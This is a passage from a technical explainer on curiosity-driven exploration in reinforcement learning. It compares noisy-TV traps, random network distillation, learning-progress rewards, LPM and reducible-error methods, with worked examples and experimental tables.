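Pixels worked badly in every environment. VAE features did reasonably well but were somewhat unstable, so Burda and colleagues compared only inverse-dynamics features and random features across all the Atari games. The agent with inverse-dynamics features scored higher than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the games, and the agent with random features did so in 70%. Inverse-dynamics features beat random features, which are not learned, in only 55% of the games. The learned features did seem to transfer better, though. Training with either type on one daytime level of *Super Mario Bros.* helped on another daytime level, but only training with inverse-dynamics features helped on a night-time level.

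Some of the agents learned impressive behaviour without being given a task. The *Mario* agent, trained on 2,048 parallel copies of the game, discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The agent playing both sides of *Pong* learned to keep rallies going so long that the emulator malfunctioned. A simulated ant developed a walking-like gait.

The Atari comparison is a weak test because random play scores very little in many games. Game scores are also an indirect measure of exploration. Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity so often leads to higher scores because designers arrange games to lead players steadily towards new things. But a curious agent can play competently without pursuing the score. In ordinary *Pong*, the agent tried to prolong the game instead of winning it.

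### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues did not see the noisy-TV problem in their games, so they built an environment to produce it. They started with a maze of nine rooms. The agent could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It began in the room farthest from the goal and received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only this reward never found the goal. Agents that also received a curiosity reward, based on either random or inverse-dynamics features, typically learned to reach it every time.

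They then added a television and an action that changed the channel. This drastically slowed learning with both kinds of features. Random features cannot filter out the picture, and inverse-dynamics features should retain it because, like the coin's light, it is evidence of the agent's action. With enough training, some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

These escapes do not refute the argument, because the agents had a task reward as well as curiosity. An agent that happened to reach the goal found a reward that could compete with the television, and an agent driven only by curiosity would not have had that reward. The result is still a useful correction to the thought experiment, in which the agent never leaves.

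*How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Atari game *Bank Heist* also contains a noisy-TV trap. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random locations whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. Dropped dynamite also explodes at unpredictable times. An agent using inverse-dynamics features explored at first, then repeatedly drove in and out of mazes while dropping dynamite.

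### Random network distillation

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, proposed a bonus that does not require the agent to predict what happens next. Random network distillation (RND) uses two networks:

1. The target network, f, turns an observation into a list of numbers. Its weights are random and never change.
2. The predictor network, f̂, receives the same observation and learns to produce the same numbers. It trains only on observations the agent has collected.
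3. When the agent reaches s′, it receives the reward ‖f̂(s′) − f(s′)‖².

The target's outputs have no meaning in themselves, but the predictor should match them well only for observations similar to those it has trained on. Its prediction error therefore measures novelty. Burda and colleagues tested this by training predictors on images of handwritten digits, using many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. Predictors trained on more examples of that digit had smaller errors on new images of it.

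"Exploration by Random Network Distillation" lists four causes of prediction error: too little training data, a random target, a model that lacks the necessary information or capacity, and a training process that fails to find the best solution. Only the first is useful for exploration. Random network distillation (RND) trains a predictor to match the output of a fixed target network. This removes randomness in the target, because the target network always gives the same output for the same observation. The predictor also has enough information and capacity, because it receives the same input as the target network and can have the same architecture. Imperfect training remains a possible source of error.

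In the coin example, a forward model has to predict whether the light will come on, which is impossible. With RND, the predictor only has to output f(on) or f(off) once the light's state is known. After a few presses, it has learned both outputs, and the reward falls towards zero even though the next toss is as uncertain as before.

The main test was *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. The controller sometimes repeated the previous action to prevent agents from memorising a sequence of moves. Burda and colleagues also tested a forward-model bonus that differed from RND only in what the network had to predict. The table gives average final scores for four of the six games they used.

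| | Montezuma's Revenge | Private Eye | Venture | Gravitar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RND | 8,152 | 8,666 | 1,859 | 3,906 |
| Forward-model error | 400 | 33 | 1,712 | 3,371 |
| No bonus | 2,497 | 105 | 0 | 3,426 |
| Average human | 4,753 | 69,571 | 1,188 | 3,351 |

RND's 2018 score on *Montezuma's Revenge* was a landmark. The best earlier method that used neither human demonstrations nor the game's internal state had averaged about 3,700. The best RND agents often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run completed the level. With no task reward, RND agents explored more when their intrinsic return continued past "game over", and one found 21 rooms. If the return stops there, an agent that fails a risky jump towards an unexplored room can lose all its future intrinsic reward.

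The agent did worse at *Montezuma's Revenge* with the forward-model bonus than with no bonus. It ended up moving back and forth between two rooms, because the unreliable controller made it impossible to predict whether the next step would take it through the doorway. The controller is unreliable for every movement, but elsewhere this shifts the character by only a few pixels. At the doorway, it determines which room fills the screen, which is probably why the agent settled there.

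### When the input is itself noise

RND is not immune to a screen of static, although OpenAI described it as "immune to the noisy-TV problem". The description holds for a coin, which produces only two observations. But a screen of 200 black or white pixels has 2²⁰⁰ possible patterns, so the agent will practically never see the same one twice. The target network's output for each pattern is fixed, but the predictor has not trained on that pattern, so RND scores every frame of static as new.

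RND needs its predictor to generalise by the right amount. If the predictor matched the target on every input, the bonus would vanish even in unexplored rooms. If it generalises too little, every new frame of static earns a bonus. Training does not teach the predictor to treat two frames of static as equivalent but two unfamiliar rooms as different.

In Jarrett and colleagues' maze, RND explored everything when the blocks moved at random, since the agent kept seeing the same few objects in different places. It did worse with random pixels, and much worse when the agent could produce them on demand. In Mavor-Parker and colleagues' grid of rooms, RND explored well, except when the agent had an extra action that only replaced about half of the next observation with random numbers. In *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, an action that replaced the screen with random photographs trapped agents using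 either RND or inverse-dynamics features. The choice of input can matter as much as the method. In Bhaskara and Wang's 2026 grid world, RND failed when it received the noisy pixels but not when it received the agent's position.

The next table summarises which kinds of unpredictability the two remedies can handle.

| | Inverse-dynamics features | RND |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the observation | Yes, if unrelated to the agent's actions | Only if the noisy observations become familiar |
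| Randomness in the transition | Only if the features leave it out | Yes, if the outcomes are few and recur |
| Noise on demand | No | Only if the outcomes are few and recur |
| Lawful but unpredictable outcomes | Only if the features leave them out | Yes, if the observations become familiar |

RND resists random transitions because it doesn't try to predict what actions do. Jarrett and colleagues wanted to keep the forward model, and they introduce their method, Curiosity in Hindsight, with the example of a bet on a die roll. Someone who bets on six and loses could not have predicted the result, but anyone who knows the rules can explain the loss afterwards by inferring that the die landed on another number. Because the result makes sense in hindsight, it gives the person no reason to keep betting.

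They train a network to extract a hidden variable z, which corresponds to the die, from each outcome. The forward model receives s, a and z and tries to reconstruct s′, and any remaining error counts towards the reward. Without a constraint, z could copy the outcome, which would make every reconstruction perfect and leave the agent nothing to explore. A second term, in both the training objective and the reward, therefore penalises z for containing anything that s and a could have predicted. If the networks can represent the true dynamics and training finds the best solution, the reward falls to zero even for random transitions.

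Adding hindsight to BYOL-Explore let the agent explore the whole maze under all three kinds of noise. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the two versions did equally well with a reliable controller. When the controller repeated the previous action 10% of the time, BYOL-Explore on intrinsic reward alone made almost no progress, while the version with hindsight explored most of the rooms.

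## Learning progress as a reward

Learning progress is the fall in a model's prediction error over a stretch of learning. As a reward, it has the form

r = e_old − e_new

where e_old is the error of an earlier version of the forward model and e_new is the error of a later version. On average, each error is the noise floor plus a part that learning can remove. The floor is the same for both versions, so it cancels. In the example of the two switches, the lamp should pay a little until the forecast for it is accurate, and the coin should pay nothing.

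Whether this happens depends on which observations the agent uses to measure the two errors. The most convenient choice is the observation the model has just trained on, but using it lets noise affect the reward again.

### Why the sample matters

Suppose a model predicts a number m, observes x, and then moves its prediction a fraction η of the way towards x. The new prediction is m + η(x − m). The error on x was |x − m| and is now (1 − η)|x − m|, so it has fallen by

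η|x − m|

This reward is the prediction error multiplied by η. If η is fixed, as a neural network's learning rate often is, the reward ranks actions in the same order as prediction error does. It is highest for the noisiest outcomes because they change the prediction most, even though the next outcome will change it again.

Same-sample progress is learning progress on the very observation that the model has just trained on. Fresh-sample progress is learning progress on observations that the update did not use. With squared error, one formula for each shows the difference. Let b be the gap between the prediction and the true average outcome, and let σ² be the variance of the outcome. The average progress from one update is then

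same-sample: η(2 − η)(b² + σ²)

fresh-sample: η(2 − η)b² − η²σ²

Noise raises same-sample progress and slightly lowers fresh-sample progress. Suppose the robot's push rolls a ball 10 centimetres on average, with a standard deviation of 3, while its model predicts 6. With η = 0.1, the next push brings 4.75 units of same-sample progress and 2.95 of fresh-sample progress. Once the model predicts 10, same-sample progress is still 1.71 per push, but fresh-sample progress is −0.09 because any change makes the prediction worse. In the long run, these losses and the gains from correcting them average out to zero.

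The two switches show the same pattern in bits. After eight presses of each, the agent presses once more and updates its counts.

| | Lamp | Coin |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal before the update | 0.152 | 1 |
| Surprisal of the same outcome after the update | 0.138 | 0.874 |
| **Same-sample progress** | **0.0145** | **0.1255** |
| Average surprisal of a fresh outcome after the update | 0.138 | 1.006 |
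| **Fresh-sample progress** | **0.0145** | **−0.006** |

The lamp's same-sample and fresh-sample values are equal because its outcome is always the same. The coin's reward for same-sample progress is almost nine times the lamp's, but its reward for fresh-sample progress is slightly negative.

An agent that counts changes its estimates less as its evidence grows, so even same-sample progress on the coin eventually fades, though slowly. If heads and tails stay roughly even, the agent will press the coin's switch another 88 times before the coin's reward falls to the lamp's 0.0145 bits. After a hundred presses of each switch, the reward is 0.0139 bits for the coin and 0.00014 bits for the lamp.

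Researchers studying curricula, the order in which a learner trains on its tasks, have found the same bias. *Automated Curriculum Learning for Neural Networks* (2017) uses the term "prediction gain" for progress measured on the sample just used for training, and describes it as a biased estimate of the change in expected loss. Its remedy, "self prediction gain", measures progress on a second sample from the same task. A version based on the size of the gradient takes less computation but favours tasks whose loss varies more. In the bandit problems of *Adapting Behaviour via Intrinsic Reward* (2019), the gradient version is the absolute prediction error.

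Bhaskara and Wang state that one-step improvement on the current transition is smaller on average for noise than for learnable transitions. The derivation above contradicts this for a fixed step, but it is true of fresh-sample progress.

An agent can measure learning progress on fresh data without gathering extra experience, by scoring each new observation with an old and a current version of the model before either has trained on it. The reward then lags behind the learning it measures, so it is a good guide only if the next stretch of learning resembles the last.

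### Schmidhuber's definitions

The main method that Schmidhuber proposed in November 1991 adds a "confidence module", which learns how large the forward model's error usually is in each situation. The reward is the fall in the module's estimate after each observation. Bhaskara and Wang reduce this reward to one-step improvement on the current transition, and Oudeyer and colleagues describe it in much the same way. That simpler reward is more vulnerable to noise than Schmidhuber's.

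Suppose the module's estimate is c, the model's error on a new observation is e, and the estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards e. The reward is then

r = α(c − e)

The agent earns reward when the model predicts better than it has in similar situations. For the coin, c settles at the average error, and the positive and negative rewards cancel out. When something is learnable, new errors tend to be lower than past ones, so the reward is positive until the model stops improving. Because e is the error before the model trains on the new observation, this is a kind of fresh-sample progress.

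Schmidhuber also suggested a reward that does not use errors. Another network would learn the average change that training makes to the model's prediction in each situation, and the reward would be the absolute value of that average. In the notation above, a single change is η(x − m), and its average is η times the gap b, because random changes in opposite directions cancel. The absolute value must come after the averaging, because taking it first would give the average of η|x − m|, which is prediction error scaled by η.

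Schmidhuber tested the confidence module in a simulated two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. The model's error on the deterministic reactions fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration. The curious agent soon concentrated on states where the model could improve, while the random agent kept returning to states where there was nothing left to learn.

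By 2010 he had broadened the idea to compression progress. A model that predicts well can also compress, since a record of the past then needs to contain only the model and the places where it was wrong. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to store the history h with the help of model p, including the bits needed to describe p. After a new observation, the reward is

r = C(p_old, h) − C(p_new, h)

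Schmidhuber stresses that both models must be evaluated on the same history, including the new observation. The comparison must also count each model's length, because otherwise a model could appear to improve by memorising noise. Storing the result of a coin toss adds one bit to the model and removes one bit from the encoded data, so the total length doesn't change.

Testing on the whole history also dilutes the effect of the latest observation. Suppose the ninth press of each switch turns on the light, and the score is the total surprisal of all nine presses. The update reduces this total by 0.130 bits for the lamp and 0.078 for the coin, so the lamp now gives the larger reward. The coin still gives some reward because the history includes the toss that caused the update and the score leaves out the model's length.

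Each evaluation takes more computation as the history grows, and Schmidhuber suggests running some evaluations in occasional "sleep" phases. The systems he built used only parts of the history. Bhaskara and Wang start from a similar sum over past transitions and look for a substitute that takes less computation.

### Error trends within regions

Robots face another difficulty because they can switch between activities. Oudeyer and colleagues consider a robot that tries to grip an object and then to predict how someone will respond to its voice. If it compares its recent errors with earlier ones regardless of activity, it appears to make progress whenever it moves from a hard activity to an easy one. It can then get more reward by switching back and forth than by learning either activity.

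They also objected to comparing the error on one experience just before and just after learning from it. This comparison is sensitive to chance, and it fails for a learner that memorises each example immediately. In the formula above, such a learner has η = 1, so its same-sample progress equals its entire prediction error.

Their algorithm, Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, therefore measures progress separately in different regions of sensorimotor space, the space of everything the robot can sense and do. It works as follows:

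1. The robot stores every experience: what it sensed, what it did and what it sensed next. At first, all experiences belong to one region.
2. When a region holds too many experiences, the algorithm cuts it in two at some value of one sensor or motor setting. It chooses the cut that makes the outcomes within each half as similar as possible.
3. Each region has its own predictor and its own list of past squared errors. Both halves of a divided region inherit the list.
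4. The region's learning progress is the fall in its average error. The average typically covers about 25 predictions, and the algorithm compares it with the same average 15 predictions earlier.
5. The robot considers a sample of possible actions, finds the region each belongs to, and usually picks the action whose region has shown the most progress. Otherwise it acts at random.

The comparison uses each prediction's error from before the region's predictor learned the outcome, so this is fresh-sample progress.

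In their first test, a simulated two-wheeled robot shared a room with a toy and tried to predict the distance between them. The toy responded to the pitch of the sounds the robot made. In one range of pitches the toy moved at random, in another it jumped to the robot, and in a third it stood still, so that the distance depended on how the robot set its wheels. After about 250 steps of random behaviour, the robot concentrated on making the toy jump to it, which made the distance easy to predict. Later it moved on to the harder case of the stationary toy. It rarely chose the sounds that made the toy move at random.

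Over 100 runs, the curious robot learned to predict the stationary toy about 2.6 times as fast as a robot acting at random. The random robot did better at first, because a third of its actions involved the stationary toy while the curious robot was still exploring the easy case. The final accuracy differed little. In a typical run, the curious robot's error levelled off at 0.09 and the random robot's at 0.096, with standard deviations across runs of 0.009 and 0.004.

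The second test used a real robot, Sony's AIBO dog, on a baby's play mat. The robot could turn its head, swing a leg to bash something, or crouch and bite. Three sensors detected whether it saw an object, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. In one run, the robot mostly looked around at first. It then bit and bashed in all directions, usually hitting nothing. Later it bit the biteable toy, and finally it bashed the toy that would swing.

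Each run took hours, so Oudeyer and colleagues trained a simulation on several thousand recorded actions and repeated the experiment 200 times in it. The full sequence, from looking to aimless and then well-aimed biting and bashing, appeared in 34% of runs. The robot reached a period of regular successful biting in every run and of successful bashing in 78%. The results show that one reward can produce an orderly progression from simple to complex behaviour, but not that it does so better than another reward. The setup was also easy, since the toys returned to rest before every action and the robot considered only its next reward.

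### Comparing an old model with a new one

Dividing the world into regions is hard when the input is a stream of images. A simpler approach keeps an old copy of the forward model and compares its predictions with the current model's. Achiam and Sastry used the difference in surprisal:

r = log p̂_new(s′ | s, a) − log p̂_old(s′ | s, a)

where the old model is the one from k updates earlier. They score new observations before the model trains on them. Averaged over the true outcomes, the reward equals the old model's divergence from the truth minus the new model's:

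E[r] = D(p ‖ p̂_old) − D(p ‖ p̂_new)

The entropy of the outcome has dropped out. Since a divergence is never negative, the average reward can't exceed what the old model had left to learn, so it falls to zero once the model has converged.

Kim, Sano and colleagues (2020), in *Active World Model Learning with Progress Curiosity*, call this measure δ-progress, with δ as the number of updates between the models. It requires the agent to store every intermediate version, and more than three large networks took too much memory. Their alternative, γ-progress, keeps only one old model and moves its weights slightly towards the current weights after every update:

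θ_old ← γθ_old + (1 − γ)θ_new

The old model is a weighted average of past models, with recent ones counting most. Kim and colleagues set γ to 0.9995, so the weighted average age of those models is about 2,000 updates. The reward is the old model's loss minus the new model's, and the agent computes it before training on the observation.

Kim and colleagues tested it on an agent fixed at the centre of a simulated room. The agent could only turn, saw one quarter of the room at a time, and had to learn to predict how the spheres in each quarter would behave. In the mixed room, one quarter had a sphere that stayed still, one had a sphere that moved back and forth, one had a sphere that moved at random, and the last had an "animate" behaviour such as chasing or peekaboo. In the noisy room, three of the quarters had spheres that moved at random. They tested eight versions of the animate behaviour.

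The table gives final performance relative to an agent that looked around at random, with standard errors in brackets. Higher is better. "Fixation" means the agent watched noise much more than the random agent did, and "indifference" means it showed no clear preference for the animate spheres.

| | Mixed room | Noisy room | Fixation | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ-progress | 7.83 (3.57) | 13.79 (5.29) | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
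| δ-progress, δ = 1 | 2.2 (0.51) | 2.46 (0.55) | 0 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| RND | 1.25 (0.25) | 0.85 (0.10) | 4 of 8 | 2 of 8 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.76 (0.06) | 7 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Prediction error | 0.62 (0.09) | 0.59 (0.10) | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

Prediction error led to fixation on noise every time, while neither progress measure did, which supports the theory. The size of γ-progress's advantage is much less certain, because the standard errors are large and Kim and colleagues plotted the best five of ten runs for each method. They also gave the agent the exact positions of visible objects and information about which spheres interacted, so it did not need to process images.

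The difference between the two progress measures probably comes more from time span than from how γ-progress averages its weights. δ-progress gave the agent almost no signal because models one update apart made nearly the same predictions.

### Learning Progress Monitoring

Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM), which Hou and colleagues presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, does without an old copy of the model. It keeps a record of the old model's errors instead. It uses two networks. The dynamics model, f, predicts the next observation, and the error model, g, predicts how wrong the previous version of f would have been. At each step:

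1. The agent observes o, takes action a and receives the next observation.
2. It computes ε, the logarithm of f's mean squared error on that observation.
3. It receives the reward r = g(o, a) − ε.
4. It stores the transition for training f, and adds ε to a short queue of recent errors for training g.

Both networks train at regular intervals. The errors in the queue come from f before its latest update, so g always lags f by one version.

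The reward has the same structure as Schmidhuber's α(c − e), where g corresponds to the confidence module. For an unlearnable transition, g learns the average log error, so the reward fluctuates around zero. LPM computes the current error on an observation that f has not yet trained on.

The logarithm makes the reward depend on relative improvement. Halving an error from 100 to 50 gives the same reward as halving it from 0.01 to 0.005. This keeps large errors from dominating, but it can also reward the agent for refining predictions that are already good enough. If every update halved the error on some transition, the reward there would stay at 0.69 however small the error became.

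### What the theorem proves

Hou and colleagues prove a theorem relating LPM to information gain. They assume that the probability a model gives to a data set depends only on the model's mean squared error, through a constant c. They define the reward as the average log error under the agent's beliefs before seeing the data, minus the log error of a model that fits the data well. Under these assumptions,

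r ≥ (information gain)/c

If the information gain is zero, so is the reward, and the converse holds under a further condition.

Hou and colleagues conclude that the reward is a "monotone indicator" of information gain, which would mean that more information always brings more reward. This does not follow from the theorem. With c = 1, for example, one experience could have an information gain of 1 and a reward of 5, and another a gain of 2 and a reward of 3. Both satisfy the bound, but the less informative experience has the larger reward.

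The theorem also doesn't match the algorithm, because it measures error on the data that changed the beliefs, whereas the algorithm measures it on a fresh observation. As a result, the theorem's reward can never be negative, while the algorithm's reward must often be negative for noise to average out to zero. The evidence for LPM therefore has to come from experiments.

Another theorem is meant to justify using an error model. It shows that the reward can be negative even when the information gain is positive, if a single old model replaces the average over beliefs. But an occasional negative reward does little harm to an agent that learns from averages.

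### Experiments with LPM

The simplest test used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. An image of a 0 always led to the same image, and an image of a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. Over five runs, LPM's rewards for both transitions fell to about zero within roughly 150 training steps. Mavor-Parker and colleagues' method, which subtracts an estimate of the noise from the prediction error, took about 400 steps for this and gave the random transition a higher reward until then. EDT, which rewards observations that differ from earlier ones in the same episode, kept giving the random transition a higher reward.

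The next test was MiniWorld, a three-dimensional maze with three rooms, 2,176 reachable states and no task reward. In one version, a wall in the middle room showed static. In another, the agent saw a random photograph whenever it chose to do nothing. On average over ten seeds (separate runs with different random numbers), LPM explored the most in both noisy versions, reaching 1,434 states with the wall and 1,340 with the photographs.

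Hou and colleagues' paper is inconsistent about which method did best in the maze without noise. The text ranks LPM first in every version, but a figure caption lists EDT as the best method in the version without noise, with 1,276.1 states. The caption is probably right, because LPM's reported average of 1,347.6 over the three versions implies about 1,269 states without noise. The difference of seven states hardly matters, but it means LPM's advantage in the maze came entirely from the noisy versions.

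The contrast is clearer in MountainCar, a small physics task in which a car moves through a valley. In the noisy version, an extra control let the agent freeze the car and receive random observations. The table shows the percentage of position-and-speed combinations that the agent visited, averaged over five seeds. The ensemble method rewards the agent for disagreement among several separately trained forward models.

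| | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| LPM | 76.5 ± 9.1 | 67.0 ± 14.6 |
| Ensemble | 91.2 ± 2.0 | 61.0 ± 5.0 |
| EDT | 82.2 ± 13.6 | 53.5 ± 10.5 |
| RND | 45.5 ± 14.5 | 28.0 ± 10.1 |
| Inverse-dynamics features | 90.9 ± 5.1 | 12.8 ± 3.2 |

LPM lost the least to noise, and inverse-dynamics features lost the most, as expected when the agent can trigger the noise itself. With noise, however, LPM leads the ensemble by only six points. If the ± values are standard deviations, that is less than the standard error of the difference, which is about seven points. Without noise, the ensemble leads by almost 15 points, more than three standard errors of that difference. On this task, the evidence that LPM explores less than the ensemble without noise is therefore stronger than the evidence that it explores more with noise.

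Hou and colleagues then added a task reward and ran tests on Atari games with 128 seeds. In the noisy versions, two extra "do nothing" actions replaced the screen with a random photograph. LPM had the highest average score in four of six comparisons. Noise lowered its score by 3.9% in *Space Invaders* and 4.7% in *Up'n Down*, and raised it by 0.3% in *Ms. Pac-Man*. Another method had the highest score in *Space Invaders* without noise, but its score fell to zero when noise was added. In a small grid world with deadly lava, over five seeds, LPM did about as well as ICM, and both did much better than the other methods.

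In *Montezuma's Revenge*, LPM began to score within 20 million steps, while RND needed about 50 million. LPM's intrinsic reward had been declining but rose sharply at around 20 million steps, when the agent entered a new area. This is encouraging because most exploration methods fail at this game. But the result only covers early progress, and does not show that LPM would match the final scores RND reached in Burda and colleagues' experiments.

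### Estimating progress in practice

Progress is usually much smaller than the errors the agent has to calculate it from. Suppose the robot's prediction for the ball improves from 9.9 centimetres to 10. The expected squared error falls by 0.01, from 9.01 to 9. If the rolls follow a bell curve, the squared error on a single push has a standard deviation of about 12.7, over a thousand times the improvement.

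γ-progress tests the old and new models on the same push, so most of the randomness cancels when their errors are subtracted, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.6. LPM compares the error on one push with an average over others, which leaves the randomness in. Bringing the standard error down to 0.01 would take about 3,600 pushes if both models are tested on the same pushes, and about 1.6 million if they are tested on different ones. The problem is less severe for images of static, because averaging over thousands of independent pixels makes the error nearly the same from one frame to the next.

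A longer window averages out more noise but responds more slowly. With Oudeyer and colleagues' typical settings, an average over 25 predictions and a lag of 15, the ball's apparent progress would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 even after all learning had stopped. A robot that always chooses the region with the highest apparent progress would sometimes choose this one by chance. Such errors are most likely for noisy regions because their estimates vary most.

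A window can also be too long. Kim and colleagues warn that comparing against a much older model overestimates future progress, because the agent keeps earning reward for improvements it made long ago. The best length seems to depend on the task. Kim and colleagues' agent did poorly with a window of one update, but on simulated control tasks, Achiam and Sastry's agents did much worse with a window of ten updates than with a window of one. On Atari games, the length made almost no difference, and Achiam and Sastry could not explain why.

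Zero progress may mean that the model has learned everything it can, or that it is on a plateau before a breakthrough. Suppose a pattern becomes predictable only after 10,000 examples. An agent rewarded for learning progress that sees no improvement in the first few hundred will go elsewhere and never learn the pattern. A prediction-error reward would have kept it there because the error stays high, which is also why that reward keeps an agent in front of a television showing unpredictable images.

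Oudeyer and colleagues' simulated robot reached a plateau of this kind. At first, one region contained both the random toy and the stationary toy, and its error was rising, so the robot avoided it. The robot's occasional random actions still added examples to the region, and eventually the algorithm split it. The error for the stationary toy then began to fall. Without those random actions, the robot might never have discovered that the stationary toy was the most interesting thing in the room.

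The learning-progress reward can also disappear too early. In Achiam and Sastry's version of MountainCar, the forward model, which predicts how the car moves, converged so quickly that the reward fell to exactly zero before the agent had learned to escape the valley.

**Signed or absolute progress.** Most of the methods above use signed progress, so an agent loses reward when its predictions get worse. This can drive the agent away from a place that has just changed, where it has something new to learn. Chartouny, Girard and Khamassi, in *Why learning progress needs absolute values*, argue for rewarding the size of the change in either direction. But an agent can then earn reward by forgetting, which signed progress penalizes, as well as by relearning.

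Absolute progress rewards noise even when nothing changes and the agent forgets nothing, because random ups and downs that would cancel in signed progress add up instead. With the window above, the ball that the robot has already mastered would yield an average absolute progress of about 2.2 per push, all from noise. The agent would need to average away most of the noise before taking the absolute value, as Schmidhuber's 1991 alternative does. *GRIMGEP*, which concerns agents that set their own goals as images, reports that absolute learning progress can separate controllable from uncontrollable parts of the environment when designers supply suitable features, but often falls short when the agent has only raw images.

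## Reducible error as a reward

Learning progress rewards an agent for how fast its model is improving. Reducible error rewards it for how much improvement is left. The reward is the model's current error minus the noise floor:

r = e − e_floor

When prediction error stops falling and reaches a plateau, learning progress gives no reward. Reducible error stays above zero if there is still something to learn, so the agent is still rewarded for staying.

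On average, this leaves only the squared bias or, with surprisal, the divergence. The robot whose model predicts that the ball will roll 6 centimetres would receive a reward of 16 per push, which is its expected squared error of 25 minus the floor of 9. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, call this quantity the excess risk and propose it as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, call it regret.

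After eight presses of each switch, the reducible surprisal is 0.152 bits for the lamp and 0 for the coin. The agent now prefers the lamp, and its reward for pressing the lamp's switch shrinks towards zero as the forecast improves. But calculating these values requires the true probabilities, which the agent does not have, so every practical version of this reward depends on an estimate of the irreducible surprisal.

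### From learning progress to reducible error

Bhaskara and Wang derive the reward from a broad kind of learning progress. After each update, they ask how much the model's error has fallen on every transition the agent has visited so far. Write e(k, t) for the error on transition k of the model at time t. The reward at time t is

r_t = Σ_{k ≤ t} [e(k, t) − e(k, t+1)]

Calculating this directly takes a lot of computation because the history grows with every step. Over 35,000 steps, it would take more than 600 million comparisons between an old and a new error.

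Adding up the rewards over a whole run removes most of this work. Suppose the model's error on one transition was 10 at the visit and 7, 4 and 3 after the next three updates. That transition contributed 3, 3 and 1 to the rewards, which add up to 7, the first error minus the last. The errors in between cancel, as they do for every other transition, so the sum telescopes:

r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T = Σ_{k ≤ T} [e(k, k) − e(k, T+1)]

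Each visit therefore contributes the error at the visit minus the error on the same transition at the end of training.

Over the first eight presses, the lamp's surprisal added up to 3.17 bits. The final model would assign the same eight results 1.22 bits, so the total progress is 1.95 bits. The coin's surprisal added up to 9.30 bits, and the final model would assign its results 8 bits, so its total progress is 1.30 bits. The coin's total is above zero because its early results moved the forecast away from one half before later ones moved it back.

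The cancellation is complete only without discounting. With a discount factor γ below 1, a term that depends on the whole history remains. It is never positive, so dropping it overstates the discounted total. For a run of fixed length, the term vanishes as γ approaches 1. Bhaskara and Wang justify this limit by arguing that the agent's goal is an accurate model at the end of training, and they let the learning algorithm use its own discount factor afterwards.

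Two earlier rewards are special cases. Setting the final error to zero, as if the model could learn to predict everything perfectly, gives plain prediction error. Replacing the final error with the error after a single update gives same-sample progress.

The agent cannot know its final error during training, so Bhaskara and Wang make two approximations:

1. They replace the model at the end of the run with one that has finished learning.
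2. They replace that model's error on the recorded outcome with its average error over all possible outcomes.

The result is the current error minus the noise floor. The second approximation only removes random variation, but the first changes what the agent gains from learning. Under the exact sum, the agent can raise its total reward by lowering its final errors. When a constant replaces the final error, the agent can raise the total only by visiting places where its error is still high. It then gets reward for being where it could learn, whether or not its model improves.

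### Predicting the variance of each outcome

An agent that can repeat an action in the same state can measure the irreducible error directly. On average, half the squared difference between two outcomes equals the variance. If two pushes roll the ball 8 and 13 centimetres, the estimate is 12.5, and the average over many pairs approaches the true variance of 9. Lahlou and colleagues suggest using repeated outcomes where available, as in biological assays. A simulator that can restore a saved state also allows this, but most agents never see exactly the same situation twice.

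An agent with exact Bayesian beliefs can also average the noise over all the worlds it considers possible. In *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026), Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues prove that expected surprisal minus this average equals expected information gain. Neural networks rarely have such beliefs, so the methods below train a network to estimate the noise floor.

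Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed the aleatoric mapping agent (AMA), whose forward model has two outputs. One is the predicted observation ŝ′, and the other is a predicted variance v for each number in the observation. For each number, the training loss and the reward are

loss = (s′ − ŝ′)²/v + λ ln v

r = (s′ − ŝ′)² − w·v

A large v reduces the loss from a large error, but the second term of the loss penalizes a large v. The weights λ and w set the size of that penalty and the size of the subtraction.

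The two weights determine what noise pays. For a given set of errors, the loss is lowest when v equals the average squared error divided by λ. Once the variance output has learned this value, the average reward is

(1 − w/λ) × average squared error

Noise yields no reward if w = λ, a positive reward if w is smaller, and a negative reward if w is larger. Mavor-Parker and colleagues varied both weights in *Mario* and in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds made of connected rooms. Their results, arranged here by w/λ, largely follow this pattern. The *Mario* columns give the greatest distance covered and the MiniGrid columns give the number of new states visited, each with and without an action that produced noise.

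| w/λ | Mario, no noise | Mario, noise | MiniGrid, no noise | MiniGrid, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 598 | 641 | 115 | 107 |
| 10 | – | – | 100 | 92 |
| 5 | – | – | 100 | 70 |
| 2 | 616 | 715 | – | – |
| 1 | 725 | 814 | 85 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 568 | 516 | – | – |
| 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 | – | – |
| 0.1 | – | – | 44 | 3 |

In *Mario*, noise reduced the distance only when the ratio was below 1. In MiniGrid, a ratio of 1 was not enough to remove the effect of noise, probably because Mavor-Parker and colleagues replaced negative rewards with zero there. Rewards that would have averaged zero then had a positive average, so the agent was again rewarded for noise.

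One weakness of the formula is that the variance output learns to predict the model's bias as well as the noise, because the average squared error includes both. For the model that predicts 6 centimetres, with w = λ = 1, the fitted variance is 25 instead of 9, and the average reward is 0 instead of 16. Something learnable therefore earns a reward only until the variance output matches the model's average squared error. In practice, an agent may still explore well because the network has not yet learned to predict large errors in unfamiliar places. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction may not isolate the noise exactly and that variance estimates can be unreliable in new territory.

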